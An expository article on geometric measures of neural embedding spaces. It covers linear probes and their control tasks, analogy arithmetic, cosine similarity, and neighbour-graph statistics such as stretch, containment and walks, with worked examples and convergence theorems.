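# Geometric measures of embedding spaces: neighbourhoods, distances and paths

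## Embeddings and the three standard ways of testing them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers locate a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers can therefore treat a collection of inputs as a cloud of points and study its distances, directions and shape. Geometric measures are statistics of that cloud. The most familiar are linear probes, vector arithmetic and pairwise similarity, which examine single directions or single pairs of points. Less familiar measures describe the neighbourhood of a point, the length of the route between two points through the data, and the points along that route.

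### How a model produces embeddings

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table that holds one learned vector (a list of numbers) per token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector by adding the result of a calculation on that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. An activation is a vector that a researcher reads out from inside this stack. In Meta's open model Llama-2-7b, it has 4,096 coordinates. The word "bank" enters the stack with the same vector in every sentence, but higher up its vector differs between "river bank" and "savings bank".

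Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe consist of the table alone. Each word has one vector, often of 300 numbers, which stays the same in every context. Text-embedding models return one vector for a whole passage. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) studies an OpenAI model that returns vectors of 3,072 numbers, scaled to length one.

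Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, collected activations in a typical way. They wrote short prompts about 61 objects in six spatial relations, such as a cup above a table, and ran them through Llama 3.2. At several depths in the network, they saved the activation of the last token before the full stop. This gives a table with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate. Most measures of embeddings start from such a table.

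### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a property of the input from its embedding or activation. For a numerical property the equation is

ŷ = Wh + b

where h is the activation, W a set of weights, b a constant and ŷ the prediction. The researcher chooses W and b to minimise the squared error on training examples, then scores the probe on examples it has not seen, usually by

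R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value and ȳ the average. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than the average. For a category, such as noun or verb, the probe calculates one score per category, the highest score wins, and the measure is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Either way the probe can succeed only if the property varies along fixed directions, or if flat boundaries separate the categories. Tehenan and colleagues obtained near-perfect linear probes for their spatial relations, and non-linear probes did no better.

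However, a probe may score highly either because the activations hold the property in an accessible form or because the probe learned the task from its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to weigh these explanations. For part-of-speech tagging, which had 45 possible tags, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence. The embeddings cannot reflect these random tags, so a probe can master the control task only by memorising it. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

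On embeddings from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and still got 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes look equally informative if judged only by their accuracy on the real tags. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

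*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but disputes the design of the control task, which gives each word only one tag, even a word such as "love" that is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The control is then a memory test with little resemblance to language.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives selectivity as the standard correction. Recent work fits the control to the shortcut that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from the steps of a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model. Early steps succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.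 The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control. The average difference in area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Low scores need equally careful interpretation. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe on the activations of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 31.85% accuracy, barely above chance. A more flexible probe with an attention mechanism reached 87.98%, but only 28.24% when trained on random labels. The activations therefore contained the information, but the linear probe did not detect it. *Excess Separability* (2026) states that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the place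 where the researcher looked.

The wording of the property can matter just as much. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62–75%, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%.

Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, which a probe can establish, and using it, which requires an intervention to establish. In an intervention, the experimenter changes the activation and observes whether the output changes to match.

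### Vector arithmetic

The second standard test concerns relations between inputs. Psychologists proposed in 1973 that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram in a space of concepts, and in 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues applied the idea to word embeddings. To solve "man is to king as woman is to what?", one calculates king − man + woman and finds the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result. If the answer is "queen", the step from man to king seems to equal the step from woman to queen. The test assumes that a relation is the same vector offset wherever it starts.

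Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that much of the success depended on barring the three input words from the answers, as most implementations do. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word to the calculated point was the third input word ("woman" in the example) in 93% of cases and the second ("king") in another 5%. The offset was usually too short to move the point out of the starting word's neighbourhood.

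He then compared the method with baselines that ignore the offset. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word gave 70% accuracy, and moving in the *opposite* direction from the offset still gave 45%. These results show that singular and plural forms lie close together, but they are little evidence for a constant offset. The offset did contribute, since across all categories the standard method averaged 60% in one of his spaces, 36 points above the nearest-neighbour baseline.

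Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the exercise on a harder benchmark of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. When the input words were allowed as answers, the starting word was again the most likely answer. When they were excluded, accuracy was lower for questions whose correct answer lay further from the input words. Excluding the input words also makes some questions impossible to answer correctly, such as "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is "white".

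On Mikolov's original questions, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy dropped from 0.74 to 0.21 once input words could be returned, mostly because man is to king as woman is to *king*. They traced a notorious result to the same rule. Researchers had cited "he is to doctor as she is to nurse" as evidence of bias in embeddings, but the software could not have answered "doctor". Without the ban, it did. (Nissim and colleagues do not doubt that embeddings carry human biases; they doubt that analogies measure them.)

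Later work has restored support for part of the claim. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) separates two properties that the original test mixes. The first is that offsets point in the same general direction, which can happen just because, for example, all capitals lie in one region and all countries in another. The second is that each capital matches its own country in particular. The first property accounts for some of the success, but several standard embeddings also show the second.

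Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, retested the method on activations from Llama-2-7b. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with the raw activations, and 80% of the time after they transformed the activations with weights from the parts of the model that copy word meanings. Spelling, capitalisation and other information in the raw activations had apparently obscured the relation. In some tasks, the wrong answers still tended to be input words.

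Human ratings also support the parallelogram theory. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had six language models complete 846 analogies and asked people to rate the answers alongside human ones. Better-rated answers fitted the parallelogram more closely. But they measured the fit in GloVe vectors, so the result concerns what makes a good analogy and doesn't show whether the six models' own activations contain such parallelograms.

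### Pairwise similarity

The third test takes two embeddings, u and v, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Search engines and recommendation systems use the cosine on the assumption that a small angle indicates similar meaning.

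For vectors of length one, cosine and ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance carry the same information. The squared distance between any two vectors is ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u · v. With both lengths equal to one, this becomes

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

so the pair with the higher cosine is always the pair at the smaller distance. At a distance of 1, for instance, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle 60 degrees. When lengths vary, the two measures can rank pairs differently, because cosine ignores length.

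A cosine, like a probe, needs a baseline. Two random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened an influential finding that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, because random concepts do too. A few dominant coordinates can also distort a cosine.

### The linear representation hypothesis and curved data

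These tests share a rationale, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions, or small flat subspaces, whose contributions add up. If it holds, a probe can detect a concept from its direction, subtraction cancels what two words have in common, and shared concepts raise the cosine. The phrase spread quickly after a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers using it by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and many of these assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

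The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a model uses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of that claim almost certainly false for language models. The weak form covers only some concepts. Many examples support it, but no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of those covered. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name its model, layer, concept and dataset. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes between a model *storing* concepts linearly and a later layer being able to *read* them linearly.

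Modell and colleagues work with a looser version, in which an activation is still a sum of contributions, one for each concept present, but each contribution may move within its own subspace as the concept takes different values. The contribution for colour, for example, can trace a loop as the hue changes. Describing such shapes requires three terms from geometry.

A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks flat at close range, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. A geodesic is the shortest route between two points that stays on the manifold. Between London and Tokyo, it follows the Earth's surface instead of cutting through the planet. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The Earth's surface has an intrinsic dimension of two, because latitude and longitude are enough to locate a point on it, even though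 the Earth sits in three-dimensional space.

A shape of low intrinsic dimension can still bend through many dimensions of the surrounding space, and Modell and colleagues suggest why a model might arrange its data this way. Suppose a concept has a single value z between 0 and 1, represented by a curve, which has intrinsic dimension one however it bends. A linear probe can read z from a short arc. If the curve also bends so that other coordinates follow z², z³ and higher powers, the next layer can compute many more functions of z using only linear operations.

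### Twelve months on a circle

A small invented case shows what each test can and cannot recover. Place the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius one, with January at (1, 0), February 30 degrees further round at (0.87, 0.50), and so on to December. (Researchers have found roughly circular arrangements of months in real models, though less regular than this.)

Two linear probes, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical, recover the coordinates exactly (R² = 1 for each). No single direction gives the cyclic order. Along the horizontal axis, February and December share the value 0.87, and April and October share the value 0. Other directions separate these pairs but still mix months from the two halves of the year, because values along any direction rise around one half of the circle and fall around the other.

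A researcher who numbers the months 1 to 12 and fits a probe to the numbers gets an R² of 0.63. The best such probe gives January and June the same value, 5.5, and July and December the same value, 7.5. The researcher could easily conclude from the score that the model encodes the month weakly, although the circle encodes it perfectly. Someone who already suspects a circle can confirm it by fitting the two coordinate probes, but the probes give no reason to suspect one in the first place.

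Vector arithmetic fails for the months. The step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.50), and the step from July to August is its exact opposite, (0.13, −0.50). The analogy "January is to February as July is to what?" therefore returns June instead of August. No constant offset can represent "next month", because twelve steps must lead back to the start, and only an offset of zero does that. Feucht and colleagues similarly point out that if one vector leads from "possible" to "impossible" and also back again, it must be zero.

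Cosine similarity does fall steadily as months grow further apart, but the distances it implies are those of straight lines across the circle.

| Months apart | Cosine | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 1.73 | 2.09 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 1.93 | 2.62 |
| 6 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 3.14 |

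For neighbouring months, the straight-line distance and the distance along the circle agree to two decimals. Opposite months are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the circle. Between five and six months apart, the straight-line distance hardly grows, while the distance along the circle grows by as much as it did for the first month.

The cosine of −1 between January and July also doesn't show what lies between them. The midpoint of the straight line between them is the centre of the circle, where there is no month. The route along the circle passes through February to June in one direction, or August to December in the other.

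An average over pairs cannot show how many connected pieces a group has. January, February, July and August form two pieces, each a pair of adjacent months. January, April, July and October form four, because no two of them are adjacent. The average cosine between members is −1/3 in both groups.

Distance along the data is easy to calculate here because the shape is known. Even without the formula for a circle, adding up the six short steps from January to July gives 3.11, close to the true 3.14. In a trained model, the researcher has only a sample of points and doesn't know the curve, so must decide from the points which short steps to allow. Researchers usually do this by building a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours.

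## How the geometric measures are calculated

Researchers call such a network a neighbour graph, and calculate neighbourhood coherence, stretch, containment and walks on it.

### Building the neighbour graph

The calculation has five steps.

1. Collect one embedding per input, all from the same model, layer and token position.
2. Choose a distance, usually the straight-line (Euclidean) one.
3. Link each point to the k points nearest to it, where k is a small number such as 10.
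4. Give each link a length equal to the distance between its two ends.
5. Find the shortest route through the links between the two points of interest. Its length is the graph distance.

The procedure adds up short distances to get long ones, as with the six monthly steps round the circle. It assumes that a straight line between near neighbours stays close to the data.

Nearest-neighbour relations are not always mutual. A remote point has k nearest neighbours, but each of them may have k other points closer to it. Most researchers link two points if either is among the other's k nearest. In *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, de Silva and Tenenbaum describe a stricter rule that links two points only if each is among the other's k nearest. Another rule links any two points within a fixed radius ε of each other.

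In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of rule on activations from an image model, using 5,000 images in 100 classes. They tried k = 3, 5, 10 and 20, and chose radii that gave about the same number of links. The radius graphs broke into many separate pieces, because a radius that suits a dense region leaves points in a sparse region with no links. Changing k made little difference to their scores, and they chose k = 10.

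The choice of distance affects both which neighbours are selected and how long the links are. For embeddings of length one, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity select the same neighbours, but the link lengths still depend on how the researcher turns a cosine into a distance. Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging the whole cloud of points does not change the ratios of distances or which route is shortest.

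### The origin of the method in Isomap

The graph method comes from Isomap, an algorithm that Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. Isomap takes points that lie on a curved sheet in a space of many dimensions, flattens the sheet and gives each point a position on it. Their standard example is the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, where two points in adjacent layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet.

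Isomap links neighbours, calculates all graph distances, and then places the points in a space of few dimensions so that their straight-line distances match the graph distances as closely as possible. In one test, the input was 698 pictures of a face, each a list of 4,096 pixel brightnesses. With k = 6 and no information about the face's angle or the direction of the light, Isomap placed the pictures in three dimensions. One axis correlated with the face's left–right angle (0.99), another with its up–down angle (0.90), and the third with the direction of the light (0.92).

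Studies of embeddings often measure distances and routes directly on the graph, without making a flat map. This avoids the distortion that flattening can introduce. For example, no flat map of a hemisphere preserves all distances, but one can still measure routes across the hemisphere itself.

Tenenbaum and colleagues also identified the main difficulty, which is choosing k. If k is too large, some links "short circuit" the manifold by joining parts that are far apart along it. If k is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces, or its paths take long detours. They proved that a suitable k exists once the sample is dense enough, but a researcher with a fixed sample cannot be sure that it is.

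### Ten points on an arc

Suppose the data are ten points on an open arc of a circle of radius one, shaped like a letter C. The points are at 0°, 31°, 62° and so on to 279°, which leaves a gap of 81° between point 10 and point 1. In a straight line, consecutive points are 0.53 apart, points two places apart are 1.03 apart, and the two end points are 1.30 apart.

With k = 2, each inner point links to the two points beside it. The end points have neighbours on one side only, so point 1 links to points 2 and 3, and point 10 links to points 9 and 8. This gives 11 links, nine between consecutive points and two that skip a point.

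*A note on two problems in connexion with graphs* (Dijkstra, 1959) describes the usual algorithm for finding the shortest route. The algorithm gives the starting point a distance of 0 and every other point a provisional distance of infinity. It then repeatedly takes the point with the smallest provisional distance, makes that distance final, and checks whether going through this point shortens the route to any of its neighbours. Because no link has a negative length, no route found later can be shorter than a final distance.

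From point 1, the first operation gives point 2 a distance of 0.53 and point 3 a distance of 1.03. Point 2 is nearer, so its distance becomes final. The path to point 3 through point 2 has a length of 1.07, so point 3 keeps its direct distance of 1.03. From point 3, the algorithm proceeds one point at a time and reaches point 8 at a distance of 3.70. Going directly from point 8 to point 10 brings the total to 4.73, which is shorter than the 4.77 through point 9.

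The graph distance between the ends is therefore 4.73. The true distance along the arc is 4.87 (279° in radians). The estimate is 3% too short because each link cuts slightly inside the curve.

With k = 3, the third neighbour of point 1 is point 10, which is 1.30 away across the gap. Point 4, the next point along the arc, is 1.45 away. The graph therefore gains a shortcut edge between the two ends, and the graph distance between them falls to 1.30. Other rules give the following results for the same ten points.

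| Rule for linking | Route between the ends | Route divided by straight line |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2, both points must agree | 4.81 | 3.70 |
| k = 2, either point is enough | 4.73 | 3.64 |
| All pairs within 1.2 | 4.65 | 3.58 |
| k = 3, either rule | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| All pairs within 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| True arc | 4.87 | 3.75 |

Requiring each point to be among the other's nearest neighbours doesn't remove the shortcut, because each end is the other's third-nearest neighbour. The estimated length also changes abruptly between rules. Every rule in the table gives a length that is either within 5% of the true length or wrong by a factor of almost four.

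Cukierski and Foran (2008), in *Using Betweenness Centrality to Identify Manifold Shortcuts*, looked for such edges by measuring betweenness, which is high for a link that many shortest routes use. Betweenness tends to be high for a bridge between distant regions, but also for a genuine narrow passage in the data, and the ten points alone are not enough to tell which of the two a link is. The link across the gap is a shortcut only if the arc is assumed to be open. If the points were a sample from a complete circle that happened to miss one stretch, the link would be correct, and the true distance between the ends would be 1.41.

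### Neighbourhood coherence

Coherence measures how far neighbouring points share a label, such as a topic or a part of speech. For labels without an order, it is

coherence = (links whose two ends have the same label) / (all links)

If points 1 to 5 of the arc are labelled A and points 6 to 10 are labelled B, then with k = 2 only the link between points 5 and 6 joins an A to a B, so coherence is 10/11, or 91%. A variant calculates the share of each point's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. Across all ten points, that gives 18 out of 20, or 90%. The two versions differ more in graphs where a few points are among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

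If the labels have an order, a link between adjacent labels should count for more than a link between opposite extremes. One then takes the difference between the labels at the two ends of each link,

δ(i, j) = |t(i) − t(j)|

where t(i) is the rank of point i's label, and reports how often each difference occurs. Zhao (2026) used this version in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, a study of sentences about states of mind. Zhao had assigned each sentence to one of seven ordered tiers, from "Collapse" to "Unity".

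If the ten points on the arc are divided into five tiers of two, with k = 2, five of the 11 links join points in the same tier and the other six join points in adjacent tiers. Coherence on unordered labels would be only 45%, although the tiers follow the arc perfectly. Small groups have few internal links and many across their borders, so a low share of links between equal labels can result from a fine division of the data as well as from disorder.

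Coherence depends only on which points are linked, not on how long the links are. It is also a local measure, so a group of two tight clusters at opposite ends of the space can score close to 100%.

### Stretch

Stretch compares two distances between the same pair of points:

stretch(i, j) = d_G(i, j) / d_E(i, j)

where d_G is the graph distance and d_E the straight-line distance. For the ends of the arc with k = 2, it is 4.73/1.30 = 3.64, against a true value of 3.75. With k = 3 it is 1.00.

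Researchers usually report an average over many pairs, which can hide the most interesting pairs. Over all 45 pairs of points on the arc, the average stretch with k = 2 is only 1.33, because neighbouring points have a stretch of 1 and most pairs are not far apart. Averages grouped by distance, or by the labels of the two points, show more of the shape.

It is tempting to take any stretch above 1 as a sign of curvature. Zhao, for instance, interprets such values as evidence of "non-Euclidean structure". But stretch cannot fall below 1 when the links have their straight-line lengths. Suppose the shortest route from i to j passes through the points v₀ = i, v₁, v₂, and so on to vₘ = j. By the triangle inequality, going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Applied at each intermediate point in turn, this gives

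d_E(v₀, v₁) + d_E(v₁, v₂) + … + d_E(vₘ₋₁, vₘ) ≥ d_E(v₀, vₘ)

The left side is the graph distance and the right side is the straight-line distance, so the ratio of the first to the second is at least 1. It equals 1 only if the two points have a direct link or if every intermediate point lies on the straight line between them, in order. In a real sample, pairs without a direct link almost never meet the second condition. The average ratio is therefore above 1 for practically any data, curved or flat, unless the graph links every pair.

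For example, consider a flat grid of squares with sides of length 1, where each corner is a point linked to the points one side away. The shortest path between opposite corners of a square follows two sides and has length 2, while the straight-line distance is 1.41. The stretch is 1.41 for every pair of points on the same diagonal, however small the squares are. Because the grid has no curvature, the excess comes from the directions of the links.

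Stretch also depends on k. A point's three nearest neighbours include its two nearest, so the graph for k = 3 contains every link of the graph for k = 2. Adding links cannot lengthen a route, so every stretch falls or stays the same as k grows, until all points are directly linked and every value is 1. In Zhao's data, the mean for the embedding model BGE fell from 2.36 at k = 10 to 1.82 at k = 30. Values from different studies are comparable only if k and the number of points match.

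The lower bound of 1 is guaranteed only if the distance obeys the triangle inequality. One minus the cosine is a common substitute for distance, but it violates this inequality. On the arc, it is 0.53 between points 1 and 3, but the two steps through point 2, about 0.14 each, total only 0.286, so the stretch of the pair would be 0.54. Anyone who reports a stretch below 1 has probably used such a substitute or measured the route and the straight line in different ways.

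### Containment

Containment concerns the points along a route. Take two members of a group, find the shortest route between them, and calculate

containment(i, j) = (intermediate points inside the group) / (intermediate points)

The group's score is the average over pairs of its members. In the version used by Tětková and colleagues, a pair with a direct link scores 1, since nothing lies between them, and a pair with no route scores 0. A low group score can therefore reflect routes that leave the group, a disconnected graph, or both. When they left out the pairs without a route, the scores from their fragmented radius graphs came close to those from the nearest-neighbour graphs.

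The measure is the degree to which a group of points is convex. In flat space, a region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. On a manifold, geodesics replace straight lines, so a crescent-shaped group can be convex if the data bend in the same way.

On the arc with k = 2, group A has a containment of 1, because every route among points 1 to 5 stays among those points. A different group, made up of the two points at each end (1, 2, 9 and 10), has six pairs. Points 1 and 2 have a direct link, as do points 9 and 10, so these two pairs score 1. The routes for the other four pairs run through points 3 to 8, which are outside the group, so these pairs score 0. The average is 0.33. With k = 3, the shortcut edge connects the two ends, so every route stays inside the group. Containment rises to 1, which means the group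 is now perfectly convex.

Definitions differ in which points they count. Zhao's counts every point on the route, including the two ends, which belong to the group by construction. A route whose only intermediate point is outside the group therefore scores 0.67, whereas it would score 0 if the ends were excluded. Zhao also reports a stricter statistic, the share of routes that never leave the group.

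It also matters whether the labels come from the dataset or from the model's own predictions. Tětková and colleagues chose predictions, so that a group consists of the inputs that the model assigns to the same class, including the ones it gets wrong. Labels from the dataset group inputs that people consider to belong together, whatever the model predicts.

### Walks

To define a walk, the researcher chooses a starting point, a rule for picking the next neighbour and a rule for stopping. Unlike a shortest route, a walk does not need a fixed destination. The researcher records the labels along the walk in order, and where it ends.

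The simplest rule is the greedy one, in which the walk always moves to the nearest unvisited neighbour. If the walk could revisit points, it would often move back and forth forever between two points that are each other's nearest neighbour. Zhao used this rule with cosine similarity and stopped each walk when it reached the highest tier or a maximum number of steps.

On the arc with k = 2, a greedy walk from point 1 visits every point in order and reaches point 10 after nine steps. Point 5 has two equally near neighbours, so a walk starting there can go either way. If it goes to point 4, it continues to point 1 and stops there, because it has already visited all of point 1's neighbours. With k = 3, it would cross the shortcut edge to point 10 instead. A walk's outcome can therefore depend on a tie, a dead end or a single edge.

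Random walks choose among the neighbours by chance, often with unequal probabilities. In Zhao's guided version, a linear probe first predicts a numerical score for each sentence from its embedding. The walk may move only to neighbours whose predicted score is higher by more than a small tolerance. Each such neighbour j receives a value

U(i, j) = a·cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) + b·Δ − c·Δ²

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two embeddings, Δ is the gain in predicted score, and a, b and c are weights that the researcher sets. The cosine term favours similar sentences. The other two terms together are largest when Δ = b/(2c), so the rule favours moderate gains over large jumps. The probability of each move is

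P(j | i) = exp(U(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(U(i, m)/τ)

with the sum over all permitted neighbours m. The "temperature" τ controls the amount of chance: at a low τ the walk almost always takes the neighbour with the highest value, and at a high τ it chooses almost evenly. It stops when no permitted neighbour remains or when it reaches the maximum number of steps.

A guided walk's rule allows only uphill steps. If "uphill" on the arc means towards the top of the circle, every such walk with k = 2 ends at point 4, the highest point, whatever its label. The final position then reflects the chosen direction. The labels along the way give more information about how the data are arranged, though a rule that penalises large jumps also makes intermediate scores more likely.

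### Null baselines

A null baseline is the value that a measure takes on data without the structure in question. For coherence, the researcher keeps the points and the graph but shuffles the labels. The average over all shuffles is the share of all pairs, linked or not, that have equal labels:

expected coherence = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of points and n_c the number with label c. For the arc with five A's and five B's, 20 of the 45 pairs match, or 44%, against an observed 91%. Unequal groups raise the baseline: with 90 A's and 10 B's, 82% of pairs match by chance. For the five ordered tiers, 11% of random pairs fall in the same tier, 36% in adjacent tiers and 53% further apart. The observed shares were 45%, 55% and 0%, which makes the order much more visible than the single figure of 45% did.

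The shuffles also show how often random labelling would give a coherence at least as high. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten points A, and only two of them (the first five points and the last five) give a coherence of 10/11 or more, so the probability is 0.8%. With thousands of points there are too many arrangements to list, so researchers draw a random sample of shuffles.

Shuffling the labels also gives a baseline for containment, but its value depends on how the score is calculated. Tětková and colleagues obtained baselines of about 1/C for C classes of similar size: 25% for four classes of human movement, 5% for 20 newsgroup topics and 0.13% for 1,000 classes of images. The baseline is higher in a small graph, because more pairs are directly linked and automatically score 1. For two groups of five on the arc, it is 0.53. Counting the end points of each route raises it further.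 With seven equal groups, a route of four points has an expected score of about 0.57 if the end points count and 0.14 if they do not.

Overall stretch is calculated without labels, so shuffling them does not change it. It must instead be compared with the stretch of an equal number of points that have no curved structure, using the same k, because even random points in many dimensions can have a stretch well above 1. These points can be drawn from a multivariate normal distribution with the same averages, variances and correlations as the embeddings, then rescaled to length one if the embeddings have that length. Another option is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the points, but this also destroys the correlations, so the shuffled points spread over more dimensions than the originals. Shuffling labels is the right test only for the claim that stretch is lower within groups than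 between them.

Each claim about a walk needs its own baseline. Suppose a greedy walk continues until it reaches a target group, and the researcher reports how often it passes through an intermediate group first. With shuffled labels, the walk takes the same steps but meets the labels in random order. It then meets the intermediate group first half the time if the two groups are equally large, and 75% of the time if the intermediate group is three times as large. For a guided walk, the researcher should also retrain the probe on the shuffled scores and rerun the walks, because the original probe has already learned where the high scores lie.

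Shuffling individual labels is valid only if any label could have fallen on any point, which is often not the case. If a dataset contains ten rewordings of each sentence, the rewordings will be neighbours and share a label, so coherence will be high even if the model encodes nothing beyond the wording. Shuffling individual labels breaks up these groups and makes the result look more impressive than it is. Shuffling whole groups together avoids this, much as the probe control for written reasoning steps shuffled labels only among activations at the same position.

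## What mathematics says neighbour graphs can recover

The wrong graphs of the ten-point arc were easy to spot because the arc's length was known in advance. The true lengths in a cloud of embeddings are unknown, but mathematicians have worked out how densely a manifold must be sampled, and how short the links must be, for a graph distance to be reliable.

### Conditions for an accurate graph distance

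Bernstein, de Silva, Langford and Tenenbaum proved the main theorem in 2000, to support Isomap. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic (2017), in *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation*, prove it again and extend it to more general surfaces. It concerns graphs that link all points within a fixed radius ε and give each link its straight-line length. Two other quantities matter:

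- g, the sampling gap, is the greatest distance from any place on the manifold to the nearest sample point.
- κ, the curvature, is 1 divided by the radius of the tightest bend in any geodesic.

If g is at most a quarter of ε, the graph distance d_G cannot be much longer than the geodesic distance d_M:

d_G ≤ (1 + 4g/ε) · d_M

To see why, suppose we mark the geodesic at intervals of at most ε/2 and move from each mark to the nearest sample point, which is at most g away. Consecutive sample points are then at most ε/2 + 2g apart, which is no more than ε, so the graph links them. Each step adds at most 2g to the length, and there are about 2d_M/ε steps, so this route exceeds the geodesic's length by at most a fraction 4g/ε. The shortest route in the graph is no longer than this one.

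The second inequality limits how far the graph distance can fall short. If κε is at most 1/3, and ε is smaller than the distance between separate folds of the manifold, then

d_M ≤ (1 + 0.2κ²ε²) · d_G

Each link cuts slightly inside the bend, but little length is lost when the link is short relative to the bend's radius. The condition about folds rules out shortcut edges, which could make the error arbitrarily large.

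The first inequality sets a lower limit on ε and the second an upper limit. Links must be long compared with the gaps between points, or routes zigzag, but short compared with the bends and the distance between folds. In a sparse sample, no radius may satisfy both conditions. On the ten-point arc, g is 0.27, so ε would have to be at least 1.08 for the first condition and at most 0.33 for the second. With about 30 points, some radius would satisfy both, and nearly 300 points would guarantee that the graph distance is at most 10% too long. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Ten points and a radius of 1.2 gave an error of only 5%, although that radius fails the second condition and so the result was not guaranteed.

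Arias-Castro and Le Gouic also prove that, with dense enough sampling and short enough links, every shortest route in the graph runs close to some geodesic. Containment depends on this result because containment concerns the points along the route. However, two points can have more than one geodesic between them. January and July have two, one through spring and one through autumn, and small chance differences in the sample determine which one the graph's shortest route follows.

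### Why more data may not help if k stays fixed

The theorem requires g/ε to shrink as the sample grows. A graph with a fixed number of neighbours does not meet this requirement, because the links shorten at the same rate as the gaps.

Davis and Sethuraman (2017) illustrate the problem in *Approximating Geodesics via Random Points* with the square grid described earlier, where k = 4. The shortest route along the grid from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length 2, however fine the grid, while the straight-line distance is √2, or about 1.41.

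Links in more directions reduce the error. Increasing k to 8 adds the diagonals, and the worst error in any direction falls from 41% to 8%. With k = 24, the worst error is below 3% and g is a quarter of the longest link, which is the theorem's condition.

Random points offer a greater variety of directions than a grid does, but Davis and Sethuraman leave open whether graph distances converge when k is fixed. Their proofs are for radius graphs in which the number of neighbours grows without limit. Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, require k to grow somewhat faster than log n, where n is the number of points, and note that the graph is disconnected if k is smaller than that. The natural logarithm is 7.6 for 2,000 points and 11.5 for 100,000. These values are only a rough guide, but they suggest that k = 10 leaves little margin and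 that a researcher who collects more data should also increase k.

### Counting hops draws routes to sparse regions

Some researchers count the links on a route instead of adding up their lengths. Alamgir and von Luxburg proved that this count does not converge to geodesic distance. After rescaling, it approaches

∫ p(x)^(1/d) ds

where the integral runs along the route, p is the density of points and d is the intrinsic dimension. Places with a high density therefore cost more to cross.

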